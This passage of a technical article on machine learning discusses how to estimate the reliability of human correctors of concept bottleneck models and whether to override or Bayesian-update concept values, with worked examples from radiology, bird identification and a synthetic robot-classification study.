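If one radiologist reports a spur in 30% of knees, it may be that 30% of knees have one and she is never wrong. It could also be that half of knees have one, and she reports a spur in half of those and in a tenth of the healthy knees. Both possibilities give the same 30%, so having her read more x-rays would not show which is true. Statisticians call her reliability "not identifiable" in this case.

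We can work out how many annotators are needed by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data. Each annotator adds two unknown error rates, and the share of items with the concept is one more unknown. The data give the frequency of every combination of answers, but one of these is redundant because they must add up to 1.

| Annotators answering the same items | Frequencies supplied by the data | Unknowns |
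|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

Having as many frequencies as unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, but Ibrahim and colleagues describe proofs that three annotators are enough if they label enough of the same items and their answers depend on the truth. Even then, the model fits the data equally well if we swap "present" and "absent" in the hidden true values and turn every good annotator into an equally bad one. Researchers usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that annotators are better than chance.

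Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) showed in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* that annotators' reliability can be estimated from items shared by pairs of annotators, without any three people answering the same items. This works provided that, for each possible answer, there is someone who almost never gives that answer when it is wrong, though nobody needs to know who that person is. They suggest dividing the work so that every pair of annotators has some items in common. A hospital could collect such overlapping answers before putting a CBM into use by having several radiologists read the same few hundred knee images.

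In principle, the model itself can help to measure a lone corrector. If its probabilities are calibrated, then 90% of the knees to which it gives 0.9 have a spur, even though nobody knows which ones. Among the cases with model probability $p$, the corrector should say "present" with frequency

$$p\,a + (1 - p)(1 - b).$$

Suppose she says "present" for 80% of the knees at $p = 0.9$ and for 20% of those at $p = 0.1$. The two equations give $a = b = 0.875$. But this works only if the model's value does not influence her and her mistakes are independent of the model's. A corrector who always accepted the likelier value would say "present" for all of the first group and none of the second, and the equations would give her an impossible reliability of 112.5%. Checking the model's calibration also requires verified cases, though the same set would work for every corrector.

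*BayesPath* (2026), a system for examining pathology slides, is the closest published work to this idea. It estimates a confusion matrix for a single component, the Observer, which labels a slide once for each view it takes. It replaces the common starting value $\pi$ with the system's initial belief about each slide. It also counts all the labels for a slide as one observation, so ten views of a slide carry no more weight than one. The same precaution would be sensible for a person who keeps repeating an answer.

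If a lone corrector gives one answer per concept and can see the model's values, estimating their reliability requires some verified cases. These might come from a panel of experts, a later operation or a better scan. Ibrahim and colleagues note in their survey that even a few true labels can improve EM's estimates.

### Corrections are a selected sample

The verified cases must also be representative of the person's judgments. Bogani and colleagues found that people change wrong values more often than right ones, so a record of changed values is far from a random sample.

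This makes the success rate of corrections a poor measure of how well someone reads a concept. Suppose a radiologist who reads spurs correctly 90% of the time reviews 1,000 values from a model that gets 95% of them right, and changes each value she disagrees with. If her errors are independent of the model's, she fixes 45 of its 50 mistakes and changes 95 of its 950 correct values to wrong ones. Only 32% of her corrections are right, even though she reads 90% of the knees correctly.

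Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 32% already takes into account how often the model is right, so combining it with the model's probability in Bayes' rule would count the model's evidence twice. The same is true of the 0.70 in the Beta example, which came from auditing corrections. To estimate $a$ and $b$, an auditor needs a random sample of everything the person judged, including the values she checked and left unchanged. Software rarely records those checks, and an unchanged value may be one she never looked at.

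Agreement with the model is a poor measure of a person's reliability if she speaks up only when she disagrees with it. One score that Goh and colleagues tested rates an annotator by the average probability that the classifier gives to her labels. This is a reasonable check if the classifier is good and the annotator labels every picture. But if she only corrects the model, nearly every answer would score below one half, and she would score worst on the mistakes the model was most confident about.

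Shared errors cause the opposite problem. If a fold in the skin looks like a spur to both the radiologist and the model, their agreement is weak evidence. Suppose a spur was 50% likely beforehand, and two readers who are each right 80% of the time both report one. If they judged independently, the spur is now 94% likely. If the second copied the first, it is only 80% likely. If the radiologist anchors on the model's value, the probability is somewhere in between. EM would also raise its reliability estimates for both readers because of the extra agreement, and lower its estimate for an independent third reader who disagreed with them.

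Some methods estimate this dependence. The survey by Ibrahim and colleagues describes a version of Dawid–Skene that first sorts annotators into groups with similar errors. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (2025) models experts and classifiers together to predict a panel's majority vote while consulting as few experts as possible. Both methods use answers from several people, so neither can be fitted to the records of one corrector working alone. The simplest remedy is to sometimes ask for the corrector's answer before showing her the model's.

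### Correctors who mislead on purpose

A consistent liar is easy to handle once identified. If a person is wrong about a concept 90% of the time, then under Bayes' rule her answer of "present" is nine-to-one evidence that the concept is absent. Colluders who lie only about certain items are harder to handle.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) presents a method for finding adversarial annotators from how often annotators agree with each other. Two honest people who are right 90% and 70% of the time, and who err independently, should agree on 66% of yes-or-no questions, because both are right on 63% and both are wrong on 3%. Agreement rates across a group of honest annotators follow a similar pattern, since each pair's rate depends only on the two people's error rates and on how common each true value is. Colluders who give the same wrong answers break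 this pattern. The method uses these differences to sort annotators into two groups, but to tell which group is honest, it has to assume either that most annotators are honest or that one particular person can be trusted.

In simulations with 60 annotators, the method did well at detecting colluders who lied about half of the items and told the truth about the rest. But when 30% of the annotators were more careful colluders, who attacked only a small share of the items and made ordinary mistakes on the others, the method put everyone in one group and detected nobody. A single corrector who lies is even harder to catch, because there is no table of agreement rates.

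She could also mislead by answering well until she has earned trust, then giving wrong answers. Suppose she starts at $\text{Beta}(8, 2)$ and gets 95 of her first 100 audited corrections right. Her estimated reliability is now 94%. If the next 20 are all deliberately wrong, and the auditor catches every one, the estimate falls only to 79%, just below the 80% at which a new corrector starts. The calculation assumes that her probability of being right was the same for all 120 corrections, so the old ones count as much as the recent ones.

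An estimate that gives less weight to older answers reacts faster. With a constant step of 0.05, a reliability of 95% would fall to 34% after the same 20 wrong answers. But the estimate would also be noisier. For an honest person whose accuracy stays at 80%, it would typically vary by about six percentage points either way. Traganitis and Giannakis list methods for annotators who arrive in a stream as future work.

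Forgetting helps only if someone checks the misleading answers. If a corrector lies once in 200 corrections and an auditor checks a random 5%, the auditor will catch an average of one lie per 4,000 corrections. Checking the corrections that change the prediction most should find damaging ones sooner. But those corrections would be another selected sample, so estimating the corrector's reliability would still require a random audit.

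## Overriding the model's value or updating it

With even a rough estimate of a radiologist's reliability, software can weigh her answer instead of copying it into the model. Suppose the concept predictor gives a probability $p$ that a knee has a bone spur, and the radiologist then gives her own view. The software's rule determines the concept's new value, $q$.

| Rule | New value $q$ | What the rule uses |
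|---|---|---|
| Hard override | 1 if she answers "present", 0 if she answers "absent" | Her answer |
| Soft replacement | The probability she states | How sure she says she is |
| Probabilistic update | The probability of a spur given both $p$ and her answer | Her answer, her reliability and $p$ |

Only the last rule still uses the model's own estimate. Collins and colleagues used soft replacement and set aside "how to best take into account uncertainty at intervention time" as a different research question.

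### The update in odds form

As before, let $a$ be the corrector's sensitivity (how often she answers "present" when the concept is present) and $b$ her specificity (how often she answers "absent" when it is absent). If she answers "present", Bayes' rule gives

$$q = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that there is a spur and she reports it. The second term in the denominator is the chance that there is none and she reports one anyway. The probability of no spur has the same denominator, so dividing one by the other leaves a simpler formula in odds:

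$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{a}{1-b}.$$

After an answer of "absent", the last factor becomes $(1-a)/b$.

Suppose a radiologist with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 reports that a spur is present. Her report multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1, or 8. If the model gave a probability of 0.30, the odds rise from 0.43 to 3.43 and the new probability is 0.77. If the model gave 0.02, the odds rise from 0.020 to 0.163 and the new probability is only 0.14, so the model's value still amounts to "absent" despite her report.

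Counting the cases explains that result. If a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 knees a 0.02 probability of having a spur, 20 of them have one, and she reports 16 of those. She also reports a spur in 98 of the 980 healthy knees, so 16 of her 114 reports are right, or 14%. With these error rates, her report of a spur raises the probability above 0.5 only if the model's initial value was above 0.11.

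The formula assumes that the model is calibrated and that the corrector's error rates are the same whatever value the model gives. It also leaves every other concept's value unchanged, even if a spur makes a narrowed joint more likely.

In a CBM, $q$ goes where the corrector's value would have gone, and in a concept embedding model it becomes the mixing weight. The model doesn't need retraining, although a label predictor trained only on values of 0 or 1 may handle 0.77 badly.

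### When an override beats the model

Suppose the model is calibrated, the corrector is right with probability $a$ whether the concept is present or absent, and her errors are independent of the model's. Then whether overriding helps depends on how we score the concept value.

If all that matters is the yes-or-no answer, the model is right with probability $p$ when it leans towards "present" and $1-p$ when it leans towards "absent". The larger of the two is its confidence. After an override, the value is right with probability $a$. So overriding helps when

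$$a > \max(p,\, 1-p).$$

A corrector who is right 80% of the time improves on the model whenever $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the same condition for deferral, where a system hands a case to a person when her chance of being right exceeds the model's confidence. The condition also applies to updating. With equal error rates, $q$ ends up on the corrector's side of one half exactly when $a$ exceeds the model's confidence, so for yes-or-no answers, updating gives the same result as picking the more reliable party each time.

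But the label predictor receives a number, so the distance from the truth matters as well. The usual measure is squared error. If the model leaves its value at $p$, the error is $(1-p)^2$ in the share $p$ of cases where the concept is present and $p^2$ in the rest. The average is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

A hard override has an error of 0 when the corrector is right and 1 when she is wrong, which averages $1-a$. Overriding therefore helps only when

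$$1-a < p(1-p).$$

If a corrector is right 80% of the time, overriding the model's value improves it on average only when $p$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Because $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25, a corrector who is right less than 75% of the time makes the value worse on average, even when $p = 0.5$.

| Corrector's accuracy | Override improves the yes-or-no answer for $p$ between | Override reduces squared error for $p$ between |
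|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 and 0.70 | Never |
| 80% | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.28 and 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.11 and 0.89 |
| 95% | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.053 and 0.947 |

The gap between the two columns is the extra error from entering uncertain corrections as if they were certain. A corrector who is right 80% of the time can avoid it by entering 0.8 or 0.2 instead of 1 or 0. Her average squared error is then $a(1-a)$, or 0.16 instead of 0.20. This soft replacement helps whenever $a$ exceeds the model's confidence, which is the same test as for yes-or-no answers.

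The next table gives the average squared error under each rule for the same 80% corrector.

| Model's value $p$ | Keep $p$ | Hard override | Soft replacement | Probabilistic update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.143 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.019 |

If the assumptions hold, no rule that uses only $p$ and her answer can have a lower average squared error than the update. When the model is already sure, updating is barely better than keeping $p$, but overriding is much worse. At $p = 0.02$, overriding makes the average error ten times as large as keeping $p$ would.

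### From the concept to the label

Once the software has a value of 0.77 for the concept, it can feed that value to the label predictor. Alternatively, it can run the label predictor twice, once with the concept set to 1 and once with it set to 0, and average the two predictions with weights of 0.77 and 0.23.

The two methods give different answers because the label predictor is usually nonlinear. Suppose it computes the probability of severe arthritis from a single concept $c$ as $\sigma(-2 + 4c)$. Feeding in 0.77 gives $\sigma(1.08)$, or about 0.75. Averaging the predictions at 1 and 0, which are 0.88 and 0.12, with weights 0.77 and 0.23 gives about 0.71. With a steeper label predictor, $\sigma(-5 + 10c)$, the two results are 0.94 and 0.77.

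Averaging is correct if the label predictor learned from true concept values, as in an independent CBM, and if the concepts contain everything about the image that matters for the label. Its outputs at 1 and 0 are then the chances of severe arthritis with and without a spur, and it never saw an input of 0.77 in training because a spur is either present or absent. The label predictor in a sequential or joint model learned from the concept predictor's probabilities, so it may have learned what an input of 0.77 usually means. Feeding the number in directly is more reasonable for these models, although 0.77 from an update may not mean quite the same thing as 0.77 from the concept predictor.

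The other consideration is computation. Averaging over one uncertain concept takes two runs of the label predictor, but averaging over every combination of ten takes 1,024. With the 112 concepts in the usual bird dataset, software would have to average over a sample of combinations.

### Earlier systems that weighed people's answers

The 2010 system that identified birds by asking questions already worked this way, with the species in place of the concept. It started from a vision program's probability for each species and multiplied it by the probability that people would give the observed answers for that species:

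$$P(\text{species} \mid \text{image, answers}) \propto P(\text{species} \mid \text{image}) \prod_i P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{species}).$$

In the 2014 version, Branson and colleagues describe two ways to model the answers. One is the separate estimate for each species mentioned earlier. Because some species have few labelled pictures, it borrows from the rest:

$$\hat{P}(\text{yes} \mid \text{species}) = \frac{\beta \hat{P}(\text{yes}) + \text{number of yes answers for the species}}{\beta + \text{number of answers for the species}},$$

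where $\hat{P}(\text{yes})$ is the overall share of "yes" answers and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. If people say "white belly" for 30% of all birds and for all five pictures of one species, a $\beta$ of 10 gives an estimate of 8/15, or 53%, instead of 100%.

The other way is to estimate how often people answer "yes" when the attribute is truly present and when it is truly absent. These rates give the sensitivity and specificity that a CBM would need. Branson and colleagues point out that this makes new species easy to add, since a field guide gives a blue jay's crown colour and people's answers for other blue-crowned birds can be used to estimate how they will answer for the jay. But it loses some information, since people may, for instance, misjudge the same colour more often on one species than on another. Branson and colleagues say that separate estimates for each species usually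 do better when there is enough data.

Hays's lecture slides *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* report that, in the 2010 system, computer vision alone identified 19% of the birds, people's answers alone 66%, and the two together 69%. Computer vision also cut the average number of questions from 11.11 to 6.43. The slides point out a weakness in this second result, which assumes that users are "perfect verifiers", who always recognise the right species when the system shows it to them. The system was built to allow for errors in people's answers, but it made no such allowance at this last step.

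Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, applied the update to a person and a classifier who both name what is in a picture. A confusion matrix describes the person. For the classifier, they first rescale its probabilities so that they match observed frequencies. The probability of category $j$ after the person answers $i$ is then

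$$\frac{\varphi_{ij}\, m_j}{\sum_k \varphi_{ik}\, m_k},$$

where $\varphi_{ij}$ is the chance that the person answers $i$ when the truth is $j$, and $m_j$ is the classifier's rescaled probability for $j$. With two categories, this is the formula for $q$ above.

In one example, the person mislabeled a bear as a dog. The classifier had given "bear" a probability of 0.78, and updating on the person's label lowered it only to 0.74, so the combined prediction was still correct. A hard override would have changed the prediction to "dog".

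Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on two sets of photographs, one with ten categories and another with 16 categories and photographs distorted by noise. For each photograph, they randomly drew one of the answers that Mechanical Turk workers had given.

| Error rate | Ten categories | 16 categories, noisy pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 4.62% | 9.99% |
| Classifier alone | 6.10% | 11.1% |
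| Combined | 2.85% | 6.62% |

The combination beat the person by a clear margin, even though the classifier was worse than the person on both sets. The classifier helps because its confidence varies from picture to picture. Suppose it is right 95% of the time on half the pictures and 60% on the other half, and its probabilities reflect this, while a person is right 80% of the time on each half. The classifier alone scores 77.5%, but following the classifier on the first half and the person on the second scores 87.5%. When Kerrigan and colleagues used only the classifier's chosen category, without its probabilities, the combination did not beat the person alone on the ten-category set.

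These experiments are good evidence for updating the model's value rather than overriding it, but both concern the final category, not a concept inside a model. Concepts could be harder because people agree much less on what counts as a "buff" breast than on what a bear is, and because a person correcting a CBM has usually seen the model's value first.

### When the corrector says how sure she is

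Sensitivity and specificity give every "present" from the same person the same weight, whether she saw an obvious spur or guessed at a shadow. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a combination that receives only a person's answer is not calibrated across the distinctions she can draw between cases. Among the knees where she reports a spur, she may be able to tell the clear ones from the doubtful ones, but the combined probability doesn't take this into account.

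A supervisor's confidence can help decide which concepts to ask her about. In *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023) rank concepts by how uncertain the model is, how much the concept matters for the label, and how reliably the supervisor can correct it, which they call supervisor confidence. On the bird dataset, they measure supervisor confidence with workers' ratings from 1 ("not visible") to 4 ("definitely visible"). Taking supervisor confidence into account led to the most useful corrections on an ordinary joint CBM.

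The squared-error calculation suggests why. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a particular shape for a half-hidden tail, and a person would be right about it 60% of the time. Asking her and updating reduces the average squared error by 0.01. Now suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to an eye colour that she would get right 95% of the time. Asking about the eye reduces the error by 0.05. The model is much less uncertain about the eye, however, so a rule based only on the model's uncertainty would select the tail.

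Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's scheme uses the supervisor's confidence to choose which question to ask, but not to weight the answer. A correction still sets the concept to its true value.

To use her confidence in the update itself, we have to know what she means by it. There are two standard ways to interpret "80%". Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, treats 80% as the new probability of the concept and adjusts everything that depends on it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's method of virtual evidence treats 80% as the strength of a clue, meaning that what she saw is four times as likely if the concept is present (0.8) as if it is absent (0.2). Bayes' rule then combines the clue with the earlier probability.

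If the model gave the concept 0.30, Jeffrey's rule moves it to 0.80 and virtual evidence moves it to 0.63. If the model gave it 0.02, Jeffrey's rule still moves it to 0.80, but virtual evidence moves it only to 0.08. At the level of the concept, soft replacement is Jeffrey's rule, and the probabilistic update is virtual evidence with a strength of $a/(1-b)$.

The choice between Jeffrey's rule and Pearl's can change a diagnosis. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. Someone glimpses a patient's result and is 80% sure it was positive. The test result corresponds to the concept, and the disease to the label. Under Jeffrey's rule, the chance of disease is 12%. Under Pearl's, it is about 3%, as in a worked example in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018). Pearl's figure is lower because positive results are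 rare and a glimpse is weak evidence of one.

The same work shows that only the ratio of the two strengths matters in Pearl's rule. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.2 have the same effect as 0.4 and 0.1, and equal strengths change nothing. A radiologist who can't see the joint can therefore say "50%" without changing the model's value. Soft replacement would change a well-founded value of 0.02 to 0.5.

The rules also give different results when several people give opinions. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) attributes the difference to whether the rule assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If the model gave a knee a probability of 0.30 and two radiologists each say "80%", virtual evidence multiplies the odds by four for each opinion, which raises the probability to 0.87. Jeffrey's rule, applied to one opinion after the other, replaces the probability with the latest opinion,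 so the result is 0.80. If the second radiologist had said "40%", the result would be 0.40 whatever the first had said.

*Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) associates Pearl's rule with judging an individual from a couple of tests and Jeffrey's with judging a population from many, but it doesn't settle when to use each. For a correction, the choice depends largely on whether the radiologist took the model's value into account. If her "80%" already includes the model's 0.30, it is her final opinion and Jeffrey's rule is right, because multiplying by the model's odds again would count the model twice. If she formed her view without the model, Pearl's virtual evidence is closer, but her "80%" also includes her own expectation of how common spurs are, which has to be divided out. For example, if she expected a spur 30% of the time and now says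 "80%", what she saw multiplies the odds by 9.3. Applying that factor to a model value of 0.30 gives 0.80, the same result as Jeffrey's rule.

Few people could say which of these they meant. It is easier to ask each person for a plain "present" or "absent" and base the weight on their record, but this treats their guesses and certainties alike.

### How updating goes wrong

The update can fail because the model is overconfident, because it shares errors with the person, or because the reliability estimate is wrong.

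The model's overconfidence is the most serious problem for the corrector, because it reduces the weight her correction receives. Suppose the concept is present in 20% of the cases to which the model assigns a probability of 0.02. After the radiologist reports a spur, the correct probability is 0.67, but the update gives 0.14. The average squared error among these reports is 0.50. The cruder rule, a hard override, would do better here, with an error of 0.33.

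Kerrigan and colleagues demonstrated the effect by changing a classifier's confidence without changing any of its chosen categories. As they made the classifier more overconfident, the combination's error rate approached the classifier's own, because the person's answers had less and less influence. As they made it more underconfident, the error rate approached the person's. The combination did better than at either extreme when the classifier was well calibrated. They improve calibration with temperature scaling, which divides all the classifier's logits by one number chosen using labelled examples. Ten examples were enough to improve calibration noticeably. In a CBM, each concept may need its own number. Checking calibration is more important with joint training, because the loss on the label also shapes the concept values and may pull them away from observed frequencies.

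When the model and the radiologist share errors, the update counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a shadow leads the model to give a well-founded value of 0.80, and the radiologist always answers "present" when she sees that shadow. Her answer adds no new evidence, so the value should stay at 0.80, but the formula raises it to 0.97.

Nalisnick and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a model already uses all the information in an image, combining it with an informative person who looks at the same image makes its probabilities wrong. They also tested whether better calibration makes a better combination, as it should if the errors were independent. On the noisy photographs that Kerrigan and colleagues had used, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best combination. The earlier finding that combining beats either party alone still stands, but this result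 suggests that assuming independence makes the combination worse even on those photographs. Perhaps an underconfident classifier partly offsets the double counting.

Their other test used pictures of skin lesions and simulated people. When the simulated person saw only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location on the body, while the model saw only the picture, the best-calibrated model gave the best combination. When the simulated person was a copy of the model looking at the same picture, the worst-calibrated version gave the most accurate combination. So the update is better justified when the corrector knows something the model doesn't, such as how the knee felt during an examination. A corrector who reads the same x-ray may still see things the model misses, but she will also make some of the same errors.

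A wrong reliability estimate matters most when it concerns false alarms, because the false-alarm rate is in the denominator. With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a model value of 0.02, a radiologist who raises a false alarm in ten of 100 healthy knees (a specificity of 0.90) moves the value to 0.14, which the model still treats as "absent". If the radiologist raises only one false alarm in 100 (a specificity of 0.99), the new value is 0.62, which the model treats as "present". Auditing fifty healthy knees would usually be enough to tell these two rates apart, but auditing a handful would not.

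Kerrigan and colleagues prove that the average error of their method is at most the error in the confusion matrix plus the error in the model's calibration. However, this bound applies to the products $\varphi_{ij} m_j$ before the formula divides by their sum, and the error in the final probabilities can be much larger. In the example, raising the specificity from 0.90 to 0.99 changes the products by less than 0.09 but the resulting probabilities by almost 0.5. The bound is also an average over all cases, so it can hold even if the error is large in rare cases, such as corrections of a confident model.

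These failures make updating worse than overriding only when they give the radiologist much too little weight, as happens when the model is overconfident or the software badly underestimates her reliability. If the software overestimates her reliability, the result moves too far towards her answer, but no further than a hard override would move it. The same is true of double counting when she and the model agree.

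### What overriding has going for it

A hard override needs no audit, calibration or record of the person's past answers, so it works for a radiologist on her first day. An update has to start from a guess about her accuracy, so it will give her corrections too little weight if she is much more accurate than her predecessors.

Overriding is also predictable. She enters "present", the concept becomes 1, and she can see what follows from it. With updating, the same click produces 0.77 for one knee and 0.14 for another, and she may think the software ignored her on the second. She might click again, and if the software counted that click as new evidence, the value would rise from 0.14 to 0.57 and she would learn that repeating her answer raises the value. An interface can avoid this by counting her answer once and showing how it calculated the new value, but then she has more to read and understand.

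Some uses of a CBM require an override no matter how reliable the person is. For example, someone who asks what the diagnosis would be if the knee had a spur needs the spur concept set to exactly 1. An update would wrongly treat her question as evidence about the knee.

A reliability figure also describes a person's answers in general, so it can be wrong for a particular answer. If the radiologist has just seen the spur on a better scan, her chance of being wrong is far below the 10% or 20% in her record. An override lets her act on what she saw. An update would let her do so only if the interface allowed her to mark an answer as checked and gave checked answers a higher reliability. Such an option raises the question of whether a model should be allowed to discount a person's answer at all, which depends partly on who is responsible for the result.

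Overriding and updating differ most when the model is very sure, which is also where calibration is hardest to check. Under updating, a corrector who is right 99% of the time moves a value of 0.02 only to 0.67. That is correct if one in 50 cases with that value has the concept. But 200 verified cases with that value would include only about four that have the concept, and the same count could easily occur if the true rate were twice as high.

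## What wrong corrections do to the final prediction

How much harm a wrong concept value does depends on how the label predictor uses it. For a linear label predictor, we can work this out exactly. It multiplies each concept value by a weight and adds up the results to give a logit, $z$:

$$z = w_0 + \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

When a corrector sets concept $k$ to $v_k$, the rest of the sum stays the same, so the logit moves by

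$$\Delta z = w_k\,(v_k - p_k).$$

The toy arthritis model is linear, with a weight of 3 on each concept. When the radiologist reports a spur that the model had put at 0.2, the logit moves by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, from −0.7 to 1.7. If the spur is real, her correction has removed an error of 2.4. If there is no spur, the right logit was −1.3, and her correction has raised the error from 0.6 to 3, adding the same 2.4 that a right correction would have removed.

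Whether the prediction changes depends on how close the logit was to the boundary. A logit of −5 would stay negative after the same edit. If there are more than two labels, the edit's effect depends on the difference between the competing labels' weights. An edit that adds 2 to the scores for both "crow" and "raven" doesn't change which is ahead.

Most changes people made in the experiments left the prediction the same. In the study by Furby and colleagues, 14 of the dermatologists' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis, and 29 of the blackjack players' 243 changes altered its advice. The average change moved a concept by about half of its range, so in a linear model it would have had about half the effect of a change across the full range.

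The dermatologists' changes mostly improved the accuracy of the concept values or left it about the same, yet the model's diagnoses did not generally improve. Furby and colleagues suggest the model weights concepts differently than people do. With the accurate blackjack model, where most of the changes were experiments, the model's advice got worse. The advice improved or stayed about the same only with a model the researchers had deliberately made less accurate.

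### Scattered, concentrated and chosen errors

The same number of wrong values can damage the final prediction to very different degrees. Suppose a label predictor adds up nine concepts, each with a weight of 1, and subtracts 4.5. Seven of the nine concepts are present in every case, so the correct logit is 2.5. A corrector supplies all nine values and gets an average of one wrong per case.

| Where the wrong values fall | Predictions reversed |
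|---|---|
| At random, with each value wrong one time in nine | 3% |
| Always on the same concept, which is present | None |
| On three present concepts at once, in a third of the cases | 33% |

Random errors partly cancel, because calling an absent concept present raises the logit and calling a present one absent lowers it. With seven present concepts and two absent ones, more of the possible errors lower the logit than raise it, so the average falls from 2.5 to 1.9. In general, if each value is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, random errors multiply the average distance from the midpoint of the scale by $1 - 2\varepsilon$.

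An experiment on photographs suggests that scattered errors can do little harm. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) raised the score of every concept labelled as present in a picture, which increased accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, from 81.74% to 87.06%. When the concepts were shuffled so that the same number of scores went up but mostly the wrong ones, accuracy was 81.08%, only 0.66 percentage points below where it started. However, these edits added a fixed amount to each score, and replacing the scores outright might have done more damage.

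Errors on a single concept are harmless in the table because its weight is only 1. If its weight were 3 and the correct logit still 2.5, the same errors would reverse every prediction. It also matters how well the model could read the concept without help. Suppose the concept predictor gets the yes-or-no value of concept $k$ wrong with frequency $e_k$, and the corrector with frequency $r_k$. Overriding every value changes the average size of the error that this concept adds to the logit from

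$$|w_k|\,e_k \quad\text{to}\quad |w_k|\,r_k.$$

A corrector who is wrong 20% of the time greatly reduces the average error on a concept that the model can only guess at, where $e_k$ is 0.5. On a concept that the model gets wrong only 5% of the time, she makes the average error four times as large. Her average accuracy over all concepts is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether a given correction is likely to help.

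### Two correctors with the same average accuracy

Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrated this with the task of sorting pictures of artificial robots into two made-up types, Glorps and Drents, by body parts such as the mouth, feet and knees. Each part adds or subtracts points, and the total sets the probability of each type. Because the researchers wrote the rule, they knew the true value and importance of every concept.

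The CBM used seven concepts and took pictures only 32 pixels wide as input. At that size, its concept predictor did no better than chance at telling whether a robot had knees. The researchers compared corrections from three sources: the true values, a simulated expert who was right 80% of the time on every concept, and a large language model (LLM), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which was given a larger version of each picture and was right about 80% of the time overall.

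For each robot, software used the model's probabilities to estimate the chance that corrections would change the prediction, and it requested corrections only if that chance was above 20%. The table gives the CBM's accuracy on all the test robots, averaged over ten training runs.

| Concepts corrected on each selected robot | True values | Simulated expert | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
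| At most one | 91.8% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| At most three | 91.8% | 86.6% | 83.5% |
| All seven | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |

The expert helped most when limited to one correction per robot. Even correcting concepts with their true values improved accuracy by almost nothing after the first correction, so the model must already have predicted the other concepts well. Further corrections from the expert mostly replaced good values with ones that were wrong a fifth of the time. By the override tests in the previous section, this is a case for keeping the model's value. An ordinary neural network without concepts scored 88% on the same task. The CBM with this expert did slightly better than that after one correction and worse after seven.

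The LLM lowered accuracy at every setting because its errors were concentrated on the knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. It was right about them only half the time. Knees count for only three points in the rule, against six or eight for each of the other concepts that affect the type, and they determine which type is more likely for only about one robot in six. But the model already predicted those other concepts well, so nearly all of the possible improvement came from correcting the knees.

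The swap described earlier supports this explanation. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, accuracy with at most one correction per robot rose to 88.5% for the LLM and fell to 84.0% for the expert. Swapping the answers on any other single concept changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

The researchers also tried a second list of 12 concepts, which replaced the general shape of the feet with the six particular shapes seen in training. Over both lists, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that true values brought, and the LLM's achieved 11%. All of the LLM's improvement came from the second list, where the CBM's accuracy started lower, at 77.6%.

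The simulated expert may make CBMs look better than a real expert would. Its errors are spread evenly by design, whereas people, like the LLM, will probably make more mistakes on details that are hard to see. In practice, an expert might have a better picture than the model has, or be able to examine the robot. If not, the expert's results could look more like the LLM's.

Other kinds of concept model gained less from the same expert. The concept embedding model improved by at most 1.2 points. A probabilistic CBM, which represents each concept as a distribution instead of a single number, was 86.8% accurate before any corrections. Correcting concepts to their true values raised its accuracy to 87.2–90.2%, depending on how many were corrected, but using the expert's answers lowered it to 82.9–85.4%.

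Wrong corrections also do harm when the case that matters is rare. In another experiment, only one robot in eight was a Drent, so always answering "Glorp" would have been right 87.5% of the time. The CBM reached at least 95% accuracy with true concept values and about 90% with the expert's corrections. With the LLM's corrections, it never did better than always answering "Glorp".

Reducing a concept's weight limits both the damage from wrong corrections and the benefit from right ones. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a version of the CBM in which the weight on knees could not be negative. Since the true weight is negative, training set it to zero. This version was more accurate than the original before any correction, and an error about knees could not have affected its predictions. But correcting every concept with true values improved it by only one or two points, compared with about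 eight for the original.

### Wrong values entered on purpose

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) entered wrong values deliberately, unlike the LLM's unplanned mistakes, to find out how many a model could tolerate. They trained CBMs with linear label predictors on the bird photographs and on AwA2, a set of pictures of 50 kinds of animal, then set randomly chosen concepts to the wrong value.

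Models trained on clean labels lost only a little accuracy when a few values were wrong. This would be expected from the bird model's formula, which scores each species by a weighted sum of 112 concepts, so a few errors in random places rarely outweigh the rest. If the researchers had chosen the concepts with the largest weights for the errors, fewer errors would probably have done the same damage.

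Most of the paper by Park and colleagues is about a different problem, errors in the training labels. They randomly flipped a share of the concept labels before training the model, then corrected its concepts with true values. The results for birds were as follows.

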